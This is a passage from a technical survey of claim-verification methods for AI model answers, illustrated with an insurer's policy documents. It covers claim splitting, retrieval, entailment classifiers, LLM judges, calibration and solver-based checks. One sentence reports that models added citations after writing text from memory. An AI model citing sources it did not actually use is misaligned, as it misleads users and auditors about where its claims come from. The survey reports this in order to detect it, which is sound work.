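The methods that split most and least both did worse, though the comparison isn't entirely clean because one of them, DyDecomp, ran on different models. FActScore's method produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and human raters found overlapping claims almost everywhere. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), which introduced DyDecomp, showed that verifiers don't perform best on the smallest claims. DyDecomp uses the verifier's confidence to learn when to split, and it seldom splits. On long Copilot answers it detected only 8 percent of the unsupported responses, with a false-alarm rate of 6 percent. The splitter of Magomere and colleagues raised detection to 50 percent but false alarms to 39 percent, so much of the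 apparent improvement comes from flagging more responses overall.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) attribute the gains and losses from splitting claims to whether each smaller claim has its own evidence. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles relevant to each. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true. When every smaller claim came with its own evidence, macro-F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.627. When the same block of articles followed every claim, the gain was small and not statistically significant. On the MMM-Fact dataset, repeating the evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

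The model achieved this gain when it also received the correct verdict on each small claim, which no working system has. When the researchers withheld those verdicts but kept the matched evidence, the score fell to 0.549, lower than without splitting. The score was 0.596 when the same model predicted the verdicts. Akhter and colleagues show that splitting can help if each claim gets its own evidence and the separate verdicts are fairly reliable, but can do harm otherwise.

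For the insurer, this favours splitting only where the assistant made two statements that rest on different passages. The decision time and the deadline should be separate claims because one can be checked against (C) and the other against (D). "You are covered if the suitcase stays missing for more than 14 days" should stay a single claim.

### Judging sentences in context with ContextCheck

The verifier in *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out references as it judges each sentence, so the sentences don't have to be rewritten first. It reads the document, the sentence and everything before it in the response. In the paper's example, a response introduces two phones and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence says, "Its body is made of titanium." The verifier traces "its" to the first phone and finds titanium in that phone's specifications.

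ContextCheck is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 96,000 examples. On context-dependent sentences from summaries of broadcast interviews, it reached a macro-F1 of 91.4, against 80.1 for the best earlier open verifier. To test whether rewriting would have helped, the researchers had GPT-5 make sentences from summaries of council meetings self-contained. ContextCheck scored 93.5 on the rewritten sentences, and 92.2 on a stricter measure that counted a verdict as correct only if it was right for both the original and the rewritten sentence. Rewriting with a language model also takes two calls per sentence, whereas ContextCheck takes one.

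The test probably overstates ContextCheck's accuracy. Both summary datasets came from the same process as part of its training data, and a panel of four language models supplied the labels. The researchers kept only sentences on which all four models agreed, which removed many of the hard cases. Most of ContextCheck's lead must come from its training rather than from the context it reads. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested the same model without the preceding sentences, its score on the council meetings fell only from 92.2 to 88.6, still well above the 79.7 of the next-best open verifier.

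An insurer could still use this method with two changes. ContextCheck gives the verifier only the response so far, but "The same limit applies" depends on the customer's question and an earlier reply, so the verifier would need the whole conversation. ContextCheck also gives one verdict per sentence, so the decision time and the deadline can't be judged separately. Splitting the sentence at the "and" and giving the verifier the whole conversation with each part would solve both problems without any rewriting.

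### Reported and asserted claims

Suppose the customer writes, "The airline told me I have a month to file," and the assistant answers, "The airline may have said a month, but our policy gives you 21 days." The answer is right, but a splitter that drops "the airline may have said" will extract the claim "you have a month to file", and the verifier will report a contradiction.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much a judge can distort a result by treating a report of an error as a new error. Three AI agents plan a trip together, and the booking agent has instructions to name the wrong destination. An LLM judge compared each agent's output with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that contradicted them. The average share of facts with a flagged contradiction was 0.289 when the agents worked alone and 0.554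 when each agent could read everything the others wrote. In an early version of the study, Rodrigues had interpreted a similar increase as errors spreading from one agent to the next.

Rodrigues then had three other LLM judges label 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, a judge decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, asserted the right value or didn't mention the fact. An output such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" now counted as attributing a wrong value. Counting every mention of a wrong value, the increase was 0.1996. Attributed values rose by 0.2204, while asserted ones fell by 0.0208, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it.

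No person has yet checked these labels, and the main comparison includes only ten trials in which the agents read each other's work. In later trials, the asserted rate fell by 0.0505 when two judges had to agree that an output asserted a wrong value, but rose by 0.0161 when one judge was enough. It is therefore still unclear whether errors spread a little. The evidence of the original judge's mistake is clearer, because reports of wrong values increased in nearly all comparisons.

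Rodrigues recommends reporting asserted and attributed errors separately. In the insurer's check, an attributed claim should name its speaker, as in "the airline told the customer that they have a month", and the auditor should compare it with the conversation instead of the policy. But if the assistant attributes the claim to the insurer, as in "Our terms give you a month", it is a claim about the approved documents, and (D) contradicts it. Some cases are still hard to judge. One agent wrote "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which names a source but reads like a decision. An assistant that repeats the airline's statement without correcting it asserts nothing false but may well mislead the customer.

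### How claim size changes the score

The percentage of supported claims in an answer depends on how finely the answer is split. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, and then further ones such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

The insurer's two replies show the effect. Here are three ways to count them under the insurer's own rules from the previous section, which reject "you are covered":

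| Unit | Supported | Unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | None | All three sentences | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Claim | Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200 | The customer is covered; claims are decided within 10 working days; the customer has a month to file; cover is €1,200 if the suitcase turns up after a week | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Smallest fact | The policy covers lost baggage; this cover has a limit; the limit is €1,200; the insurer decides claims; filing has a deadline; cover for late baggage has a limit | The customer is covered; decisions take at most 10 working days; the deadline is a month; the limit for late baggage is €1,200 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

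The customer is equally misinformed in all three rows. Splitting the answer into the smallest facts gives the highest score because each wrong figure also yields a true, harmless claim, such as that a deadline exists. The score also depends on how the claims are averaged. FActScore takes the mean over responses, so with five claims, the first reply scores 1 of 4, the second scores 0 of 1, and the result is 12.5 percent. Pooling the claims from both replies would give 1 of 5, or 20 percent.

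Methods differ in how many claims they extract from the same text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Liu and colleagues used three methods to extract facts from the same 200 GPT-4 responses. RefChecker, which uses plain subject-relation-object triples, produced 5,198 facts, VeriScore produced 10,686, and TriQua produced 10,032, or 15,216 if every qualifier is counted separately.

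They also tested which way of counting comes closest to human scores, using ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 0.082 on average when they counted qualifiers separately and repeated facts once, and by 0.092 when they counted each fact as a whole. But the human scores came from counting atomic facts, so this comparison favours methods that count in a similar way.

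An insurer should record the version of its splitter alongside the version of its documents. If it changes the splitter in March, it has to run February's answers through the new one before it can tell whether the assistant has improved.

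## Finding the passages that bear on a claim

The insurer's corpus is five sentences long, so an auditor can read all of it for every claim. A real corpus may run to thousands of pages, and then a person or a program has to pick out a few passages to compare with the claim. If those passages are the wrong ones, even a perfect judge will give the wrong verdict.

### Which text to compare with the claim

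Most assistants of this kind search the corpus, put the passages they find into the model's input and have the model write an answer, often with citations. That gives a checker three bodies of text to choose from, and each answers a different question:

| Compare the claim with | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The passage cited for it | Is the citation right? | Support and exceptions elsewhere |
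| Everything the model received | Did the model stay within its input? | Passages that the assistant's search didn't find |
| The whole corpus | Do the approved documents support the claim at all? | Wrong citations for supported claims |

Suppose the assistant says "Your laptop is covered up to €1,200" and cites (A). An auditor who reads only (A) will probably pass the claim, because a laptop in a lost suitcase is baggage. If (A) was also the only passage in the model's input, the model stayed within its input. An auditor must search the whole corpus to find (B), which limits electronics to €300. Conversely, if the assistant says "You have 21 days to file" and cites (C), the citation is wrong, but (D) supports the claim.

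If an assistant may say only what its documents support, its claims have to pass the comparison with the whole corpus. The other two comparisons help locate a fault. If the laptop claim follows from the model's input but not from the corpus, the insurer should fix the assistant's search.

The choice of passages to check a claim against can change the results greatly. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts to the companies' models. They split answers into claims and checked each claim against the citation right after it, then the answer's other citations, then pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Language models judged whether the sources supported the claims, and people agreed with 93 percent of a sample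 of these verdicts.

The adjacent citation generally supported 30 to 46 percent of claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14 to 53 percent, so checking citations alone would have rejected many claims that the model's input supported. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any of these pages. These unsupported claims were less accurate. On ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Comparisons between platforms are less reliable because a different model judged support on each one.

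The experiment by Rashkin and colleagues showed that a claim can follow from a document the model never used. This can happen even when the model cites the document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an earlier finding that models added up to 57 percent of citations after writing the text from memory. A claim written this way can pass today but become wrong when the insurer changes its policy, because the model's memory won't change.

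People's citations often fail to support their claims too. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined 1,485 articles about people, with nearly 50,000 claims from the introductions and 100,000 from the main text. GPT-4o-mini chose up to three sentences of evidence for each claim and rated how well they supported it. In a pilot on 160 claims, it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another, though that agreement was only moderate.

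The main text did not support 19.3 percent of the claims in the introductions, and the cited sources did not support 26.5 percent of the claims in the main text. About 82 percent of the introductions' claims could not be traced to an outside source, because the sentences that supported them had no citation. Walden and colleagues could use only freely accessible sources, so some of the claims counted as unsupported may be supported by a book or a paywalled article. An insurer should check its leaflets against its policy terms before approving them, because the leaflets summarise the terms much as an introduction summarises an article.

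### Searching a large corpus

A typical search cuts the documents into passages, perhaps of a paragraph each, and then uses the claim as a query. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, while dense search compares numerical representations of meaning and can match "laptop" with "electronics". Many systems combine the two. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that gives a passage 1/(60 + *r*) for each list, where *r* is its rank there, and adds the two numbers. A passage near the top of both lists ranks above one that tops a single list.

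A scoring model, of the kind the next section describes, then estimates how strongly each candidate passage supports the claim. The simplest rule keeps the highest score:

support(*c*) = max *s*(*p*, *c*) over all retrieved passages *p*

Here *c* is the claim and *s*(*p*, *c*) is the score of passage *p*. A maximum makes more sense than an average because one good passage is enough, even if the search also returned many irrelevant ones. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which evaluates answers drawn from text, audio and video, takes a maximum for the same reason.

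But the maximum ignores contradictions. If "Your laptop is covered up to €1,200" scores 0.9 against (A), the result stays at 0.9 even if (B) contradicts the claim. The checker should also record the highest contradiction score, and send the claim to an auditor if both scores are high.

### Claims that need two passages

The maximum also fails when a claim needs two passages together. Suppose the assistant tells the customer, "For the €900 laptop and €500 of clothes, you can get up to €800." Under (B), the laptop counts for €300. Adding the €500 of clothes gives €800, which is within the €1,200 in (A). Neither statement entails the claim alone, so both may score low, and the checker would mark a sound claim as unsupported. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because the total depends on both rules.

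Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured this effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another describes her career. Kumar turned each question and its correct answer into a statement and had an entailment model estimate the probability that the paragraphs entailed it. The estimate averaged 0.103 with one of the two necessary paragraphs and 0.560 with both. It averaged 0.127 with one necessary paragraph and an irrelevant one, so the longer text doesn't explain the rise. Lowering the pass mark didn't help much, since 84 percent of the paragraphs containing the answer scored below 0.10.

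One remedy is to join passages before scoring them, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five candidates to 780 for 40. Kumar tried pairing only the passage closest to the question with each of the others, which leaves four pairs to score for five candidates. Even when all ten pairs were scored, the top-scoring pair was correct only 44.4 percent of the time. A model that wrote answers from the passages selected by either method did no better than when it was given all five. Filtering passages one at a time cut its exact answers on HotpotQA from 47.0 to 33.6 percent. Kumar tested answer writing rather than checking, but the results favour giving the verifier all the best candidates in one input.

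That works only if the search finds both passages. In the Wikipedia study, Walden and colleagues found that each additional sentence of necessary evidence lowered the search scores by at least 12 points. (Some columns in their breakdown seem to be mislabelled, since recall is lower for ten results than for five, but the scores fall in every column.) Cutting the documents into longer passages would help little, because when a claim in the main text needed several sentences of evidence, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average.

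Another remedy is to search in several rounds. After finding (A), the program could search for "limits within baggage cover" and find (B). *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones and runs a search for each. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four paragraphs to answer, the system's top ten results contained 82.3 percent of the necessary paragraphs, 14.9 percentage points more than the best earlier multi-round method achieved.

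Smaller questions also help the verifier. Kumar used an entailment model to pick out the paragraph needed for a later step of a MuSiQue question. With the original question, the model scored a correct paragraph above an irrelevant one 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The dataset's own sub-question raised this to 84 percent, but sub-questions written by an ordinary language model raised it to only 64 percent.

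More rounds of searching don't always find much more evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, one round missed part of the evidence for 19 of 128 claims, and follow-up searches completed it for at most three more claims in each of two datasets. MuSiQue's questions are designed so that one search can't find everything, but most of an insurer's claims probably rest on one passage. The insurer could run extra rounds only for claims that combine rules or amounts.

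### Missed, partial and outdated passages

If the search misses the only passage that supports a claim, the claim looks unsupported. If it returns a rule without its exception, or an outdated version of the rule, an unsupported claim can look supported. An auditor who reviews flagged claims will probably notice the missed passage, but nobody reviews the claims that pass, so partial and outdated passages are more dangerous.

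Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether LLM judges notice outdated sources. They wrote answers that cited internet standards which newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some tests they also saw a line from an amendment record, and for 24 of the 48 replacements the researchers had removed the entry, so that the record listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught:

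| Judge | Both texts only | Both texts and the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the cases it had begun to miss, but false alarms rose too. These judges could compare both documents, which a verifier can't do if its search returns only the old one.

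The search should therefore cover only the documents that applied on the date of the conversation. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) points out that preferring the newest document isn't enough.

### Separating search errors from judging errors

When a verifier rejects a claim that an auditor accepts, the auditor can find the supporting passages and give them to the verifier by hand. If the verifier now accepts the claim, the search was at fault, but if it still rejects the claim, the verifier misjudged the passages. When a verifier accepts a claim that the auditor rejects, the auditor should read the passages behind the verdict. If they are outdated or omit an exception, the search was at fault. If they are current and complete, the verifier misjudged them.

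Pavlíček and colleagues ran a large version of this test with 293 claims, two-thirds of them about Wikipedia content and the rest real-world claims from fact-checkers. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judged each claim twice: once with a search over a tiny collection of evidence that annotators had selected, and once with a search over the full sources. The table classifies its errors on claims for which evidence existed:

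| Where the error arose | Selected evidence | Full sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search didn't find the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Program dropped the evidence before judging | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict despite complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the selected evidence, better search could have prevented almost none of the errors. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the judge had all the evidence needed to settle the claim. The judge left 15 of these undecided, and automatic rules overrode its decision in the other 18. One rule required extra proof for any claim that reported what somebody had said, and it caught "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

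The figures for the full sources are less certain. For the real-world claims, "complete evidence" means only that the judge received something from every cited page, not necessarily the relevant text.

The system also did worse with full sources on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". It got 49 of these 65 Wikipedia claims right with the selected evidence, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Most of the new errors were confident verdicts, which suggests that passages on the right subject can make a claim look settled. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether Wikipedia justified some of those verdicts.

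Anyone running this test should repeat each verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the judge 293 identical requests a second time, 20 verdicts changed.

### Removing the evidence

A verifier can also reach the right verdict from memory, and supplying the correct passage won't reveal this. To test for this, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave a verifier a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that supported it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A verifier that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The results below are for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia content.

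| Verifier | Initial accuracy | Share of it left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on the task | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on deleted evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary training made Llama more accurate, but its answers hardly depended on whether the evidence was there. Its training examples always included the evidence, so they didn't teach it to answer "not enough information". Training on examples with the evidence deleted fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy.

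Some of the verdicts that stayed the same after a deletion were probably correct, because another sentence may have supported the same claim. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current verifiers. The insurer can easily run the test itself by deleting (C) and asking the verifier whether the documents still support "Most claims are decided within 10 working days". If the answer is still yes, the verifier may be relying on what insurers usually promise.

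### Claims of absence

For a claim of absence, such as "There is no excess to pay", it is safer to require either a sentence that states it or a search of the whole corpus. An ordinary search returns only the passages closest to the claim, so an excess may still be mentioned elsewhere in the documents.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that evidence that doesn't mention something justifies a "no" only if it is complete for its own scope and that scope includes everything the question asks about. For example, a complete index of a conference's papers can show that no paper has a certain phrase in its title. The top 20 results of a keyword search can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track if the question covers all tracks. A verifier that sees only the best few passages likewise can't conclude that the documents don't mention something.

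Three models were tested on 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and facts, but only one had evidence complete enough to justify a "no". With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" on 37 percent of the incomplete examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41 percent and Gemma-4-12B on 76 percent. Stating the rule for when a "no" is justified and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 28, 12 and 25 percent. The models did much worse when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial. They recognised this at most 28 percent of the time under the four main prompts.

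A checker should therefore distinguish "not found" from "absent". *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its judge to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a full-search procedure for AI agents' records that can establish absence only if a review of every page is completed and finds nothing. An incomplete or uncertain search isn't enough.

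For the insurer, a full review would establish that "the policy doesn't mention an excess". It would support "there is no excess" only if the policy terms are meant to list every charge. If they are, the insurer should say so in the documents. If customers often ask about an excess, adding an approved sentence that answers them takes less work than a full review, and an ordinary search can then find that sentence.

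## Judging whether the passages entail the claim

Suppose the search has found the right passage, statement (D): "A claim must be filed within 21 days of the flight." The assistant told the customer "you have a month to file". A person can see the conflict at once. Programs can check for it in several ways, which differ in what they cost to run and in the mistakes they tend to make.

### Trained classifiers

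The verifiers that need the least compute are small language models trained only to judge entailment. Given a passage and a claim, they score how well the passage supports the claim.

Early entailment classifiers were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly on long documents. SummaC (2022) addressed this by scoring every sentence of a summary against every sentence of the document, keeping the best match for each summary sentence and averaging the results. AlignScore (2023) used longer chunks of the document and a wider mix of training tasks. Both can give a sound claim a low score if its support is spread over distant parts of the document.

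*MiniCheck* addressed this with synthetic training data. A language model splits a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the claim "your laptop is covered up to €300", the two sentences might be "Laptops count as electronics" and "Electronics are covered up to €300". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, which supports the claim, and further versions that each leave one out, which usually don't. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time. Because the documents in each group are nearly identical, the model being trained has to learn to check every fact.

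These procedures produced 14,000 examples. *MiniCheck* added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment problems that people wrote to fool earlier models. A version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* is a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 35,000 examples. It takes a document and one sentence and outputs "Yes" or "No" in about 200 milliseconds.

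The right output is "No" both for "you have a month to file", which the documents contradict, and for "there is no excess to pay", which they don't mention. *MiniCheck*'s training data merges the labels "contradicts" and "neither" into one, so the insurer can't tell from the output which customers received false information. The output also doesn't include a reason.

### From a score to a verdict

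A threshold *t* turns the score into a verdict:

supported if *s*(*p*, *c*) > *t*, otherwise unsupported

*MiniCheck* uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. A classifier might give "you have 21 days to file" a score of 0.97, "most claims are decided within two weeks" 0.55 and "you have a month to file" 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5 the first two claims pass, and with 0.7 only the first does. A higher threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The insurer should choose the threshold using claims its own auditors have labelled, because a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that half of such claims are supported.

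*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) measured how far off such scores can be. Jev is a "decision model", a commercial type of verifier that returns one option from a fixed list, with a probability, and writes no text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that models of this type held the top five places in November 2026 on LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark for this task. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev on 495 claims from the benchmark. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5 percent probability of being supported, annotators had marked 29 percent as supported. Ten of the verdicts that Jev reported with complete certainty were wrong.

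An organisation can also set two thresholds, so that the verifier passes claims with high scores, flags those with low scores and leaves those in between to somebody else. The table shows Jev's results as the middle band widened. The last two columns cover only the claims that Jev decided.

| Claims Jev decided | Unsupported claims it passed | Passed claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.2% | 84.1% |
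| 82.8% | 18.7% | 87.4% |
| 55.8% | 10.7% | 91.3% |
| 35.2% | 2.1% | 97.1% |

With the widest band, Jev passed very few unsupported claims, but almost two-thirds of all claims still needed a verdict from elsewhere.

Do Rosario and Atef calculated that having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judge only the uncertain claims would cost about a third as much as using it for every claim, with about the same accuracy. Sending Astra the same share of claims chosen at random would work just as well. Jev's probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims better than they separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A random supported claim had a higher probability than a random unsupported one 87 percent of the time, while a random correct verdict had a higher confidence than a random wrong one only 72 percent of the time.

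Asking a general language model to state its confidence in words is usually worse. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence on scientific claims differed from its accuracy by 23.5 percentage points on average. A measure that combined the probability of the verdict word with the consistency of the model's reasons reduced the gap to 12.9 points.

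### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the rule of support, the passages and the claim, and it can give a reason as well as a verdict. For the claim "you have a month to file", a good judge quotes (D), notes that a month is longer than 21 days and answers "contradicted".

The result depends on the prompt. If the prompt accepts "reasonable paraphrase" without mentioning numbers, "a month" could pass as a paraphrase of 21 days. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their systems to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted or wrong about a number or time. Before publishing, they noticed that Jev's instructions also listed wrong names as a fault but Astra's didn't, so they corrected Astra's prompt and ran its tests again.

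After this correction, the two systems scored almost the same on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Astra scored 73.8 percent and Jev 73.3. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev. It detected 86 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 77 percent for Jev, but its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published counts, was also higher, at 27 percent to Jev's 18. An insurer that cares most about missing unsupported claims might still choose Astra, at least for claims about deadlines and money.

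Worked examples and explicit reasoning can improve a judge. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to list every unsupported statement in summaries of news articles. The models' average F1 score was 0.46 with instructions alone. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 0.54, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.60.

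Worked examples and reasoning do not always help newer models. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify types of factual error. One worked example raised GPT-4o's score from 60.5 to 64.7 percent but lowered GPT-5's from 49.1 to 46.4 percent. When Do Rosario and Atef raised Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, while its cost rose by 20 percent. This was a weak test of reasoning, however, because they instructed Astra not to include any reasoning in its answer, and even at high effort it used a median of 21 tokens for internal reasoning.

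Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models missed more faulty summaries but raised fewer false alarms when asked for a yes-or-no verdict than when asked to list every fault. The insurer could ask for the list and have a program mark any answer with a listed fault as unsupported.

### Reasoning over the parts of a claim

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, give the judge a fixed procedure to follow within a single response:

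1. Split the claim into smaller claims.
2. For each one, look for a passage that supports or contradicts it, and label it "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral".
3. Mark the whole claim as supported only if every part is entailed.

Applied to "Claims are decided within 10 working days, and you have a month to file", the procedure should produce this record:

| Part | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
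| Claims are decided within 10 working days | (C), which covers only most claims | Neutral |
| The customer has a month to file | (D), which allows 21 days | Contradicted |

The sentence as a whole is therefore unsupported.

The procedure raised the accuracy of four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, by an average of 3.76 percentage points across three datasets. Four ordinary models gained about half as much on average, and all four did worse on summaries of broadcast interviews. The procedure also uses many more tokens.

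To find out which step helped, Eliav and colleagues added the steps one at a time on smaller samples. Splitting the claim lowered average accuracy by about 0.8 points compared with the plain prompt. Also distinguishing contradicted from neutral parts raised accuracy slightly above the plain prompt's, and requiring evidence for each part brought the total gain to 2.3 points. Akhter and colleagues likewise found that splitting helped only when each smaller claim had its own evidence.

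The researchers also read some of the models' reasoning themselves. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found the right evidence, or correctly found none, for 72 percent of the parts it considered, compared with 97 percent with the three steps. They read only 20 examples from each of two datasets, but the improvement is large and agrees with the step-by-step test.

### Locating and explaining the fault

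Bai and colleagues train a verifier to check an answer sentence by sentence and return the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and a correction. For the filing deadline, a good output would quote (D), report an error of circumstance (which includes wrong times and places), explain that 21 days is shorter than a month, and suggest "you have 21 days to file".

The researchers created their training data by planting errors in supported summaries. A language model writes a summary that a document supports and finds the evidence for each sentence. It then introduces one chosen error, such as a swapped name, a reversed cause or an outside detail, and explains the change. The original sentence serves as the correction. The researchers produced 15,660 training examples this way and used them to train two models with 8 billion parameters each.

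On a test of 519 examples, the better of the two trained models averaged 92.3 percent accuracy across six error types and sentences without errors. The best general model, GPT-4o, reached 64.7 percent. This test favours the trained models because the same process produced both the test and their training data. On FRANK, a collection of errors labelled by people, the better trained model scored 77.2 percent and GPT-5 scored 76.5 percent. On six ordinary tests with yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-5 was ahead by about two points.

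When Bai and colleagues trained their other model without evidence sentences, its accuracy fell from 90.9 to 69.9 percent. Without the sentence-by-sentence format, it fell to 61.2 percent. Both models cost less than a fifth as much to run as GPT-5, but software couldn't read 5 to 7 percent of their outputs. They also took over half a minute per answer, so they suit a nightly review better than a check that customers have to wait for.

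A fixed list of error types doesn't cover every fault, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues have the judge describe each fault in its own words. In one of their examples, a summary calls Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin "both 39", but the article gives Armstrong's age as 38. A written description can identify which man's age is wrong, which highlighting "both 39" wouldn't do.

A second model matched these descriptions with the faults annotators had found. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67 percent of the faults, and 66 percent of the faults it reported were real. Many of the false reports from Claude and the other models occurred because the model missed a simple inference. Other false reports were about something the summary had left out, even though the prompt was only about statements the summary contained.

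### Translating the policy into logic

A fifth kind of verifier replaces the model's judgment with a calculation. Amazon Web Services offers one called Automated Reasoning checks. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model turns a policy document into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a formal language, and then translates each question and answer into the same language. A program called a solver can then work out whether any values of the variables make a set of formulas all true at the same time.

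Two such tests are enough to assign the three labels from natural language inference:

- If the rules and the *negation* of the claim can't be true together, the rules entail the claim.
- If the rules and the claim itself can't be true together, the rules contradict it.
- If neither test finds a conflict, the label is "neither".

Let *d* be the number of days between the flight and the filing, and let *T*(*d*) mean that a claim filed on day *d* is in time. Statement (D) becomes

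*T*(*d*) if and only if *d* ≤ 21

and "you have a month to file" becomes

*T*(*d*) for every *d* from 0 to 30.

For a customer who files on day 25, the assistant's claim makes *T*(25) true and the rule makes it false, so the rule contradicts the claim. Counting a month as 28 or 31 days gives the same result.

For rules this simple, a sound solver always gives the right verdict on the formulas, and anybody can check the day 25 counterexample by hand. But this guarantee doesn't cover the translation into formulas. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem if the translation drops a premise, reverses an implication or introduces inconsistent assumptions.

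Suppose the translator writes (D) as "if *d* ≤ 21, then *T*(*d*)". This formula permits filing within 21 days but doesn't rule out filing later. The solver finds no conflict with the month, so the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "neither".

Inconsistent rules are more dangerous. If the old leaflet is still in the corpus, the translator might add "*T*(*d*) if and only if *d* ≤ 30". The two rules can't both be true on day 25, so they can't be true together with the negation of any claim either. The first test therefore passes every claim, including "you have a year to file". The insurer should always run the solver on the rules alone first, which would also reveal that the leaflet conflicts with the policy.

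The translation of the answer can also be wrong. If the translator turns "you have a month to file" into "you can file until the policy deadline", the solver will correctly find that the rules entail the translated sentence, and the check will miss that the customer was given the wrong deadline.

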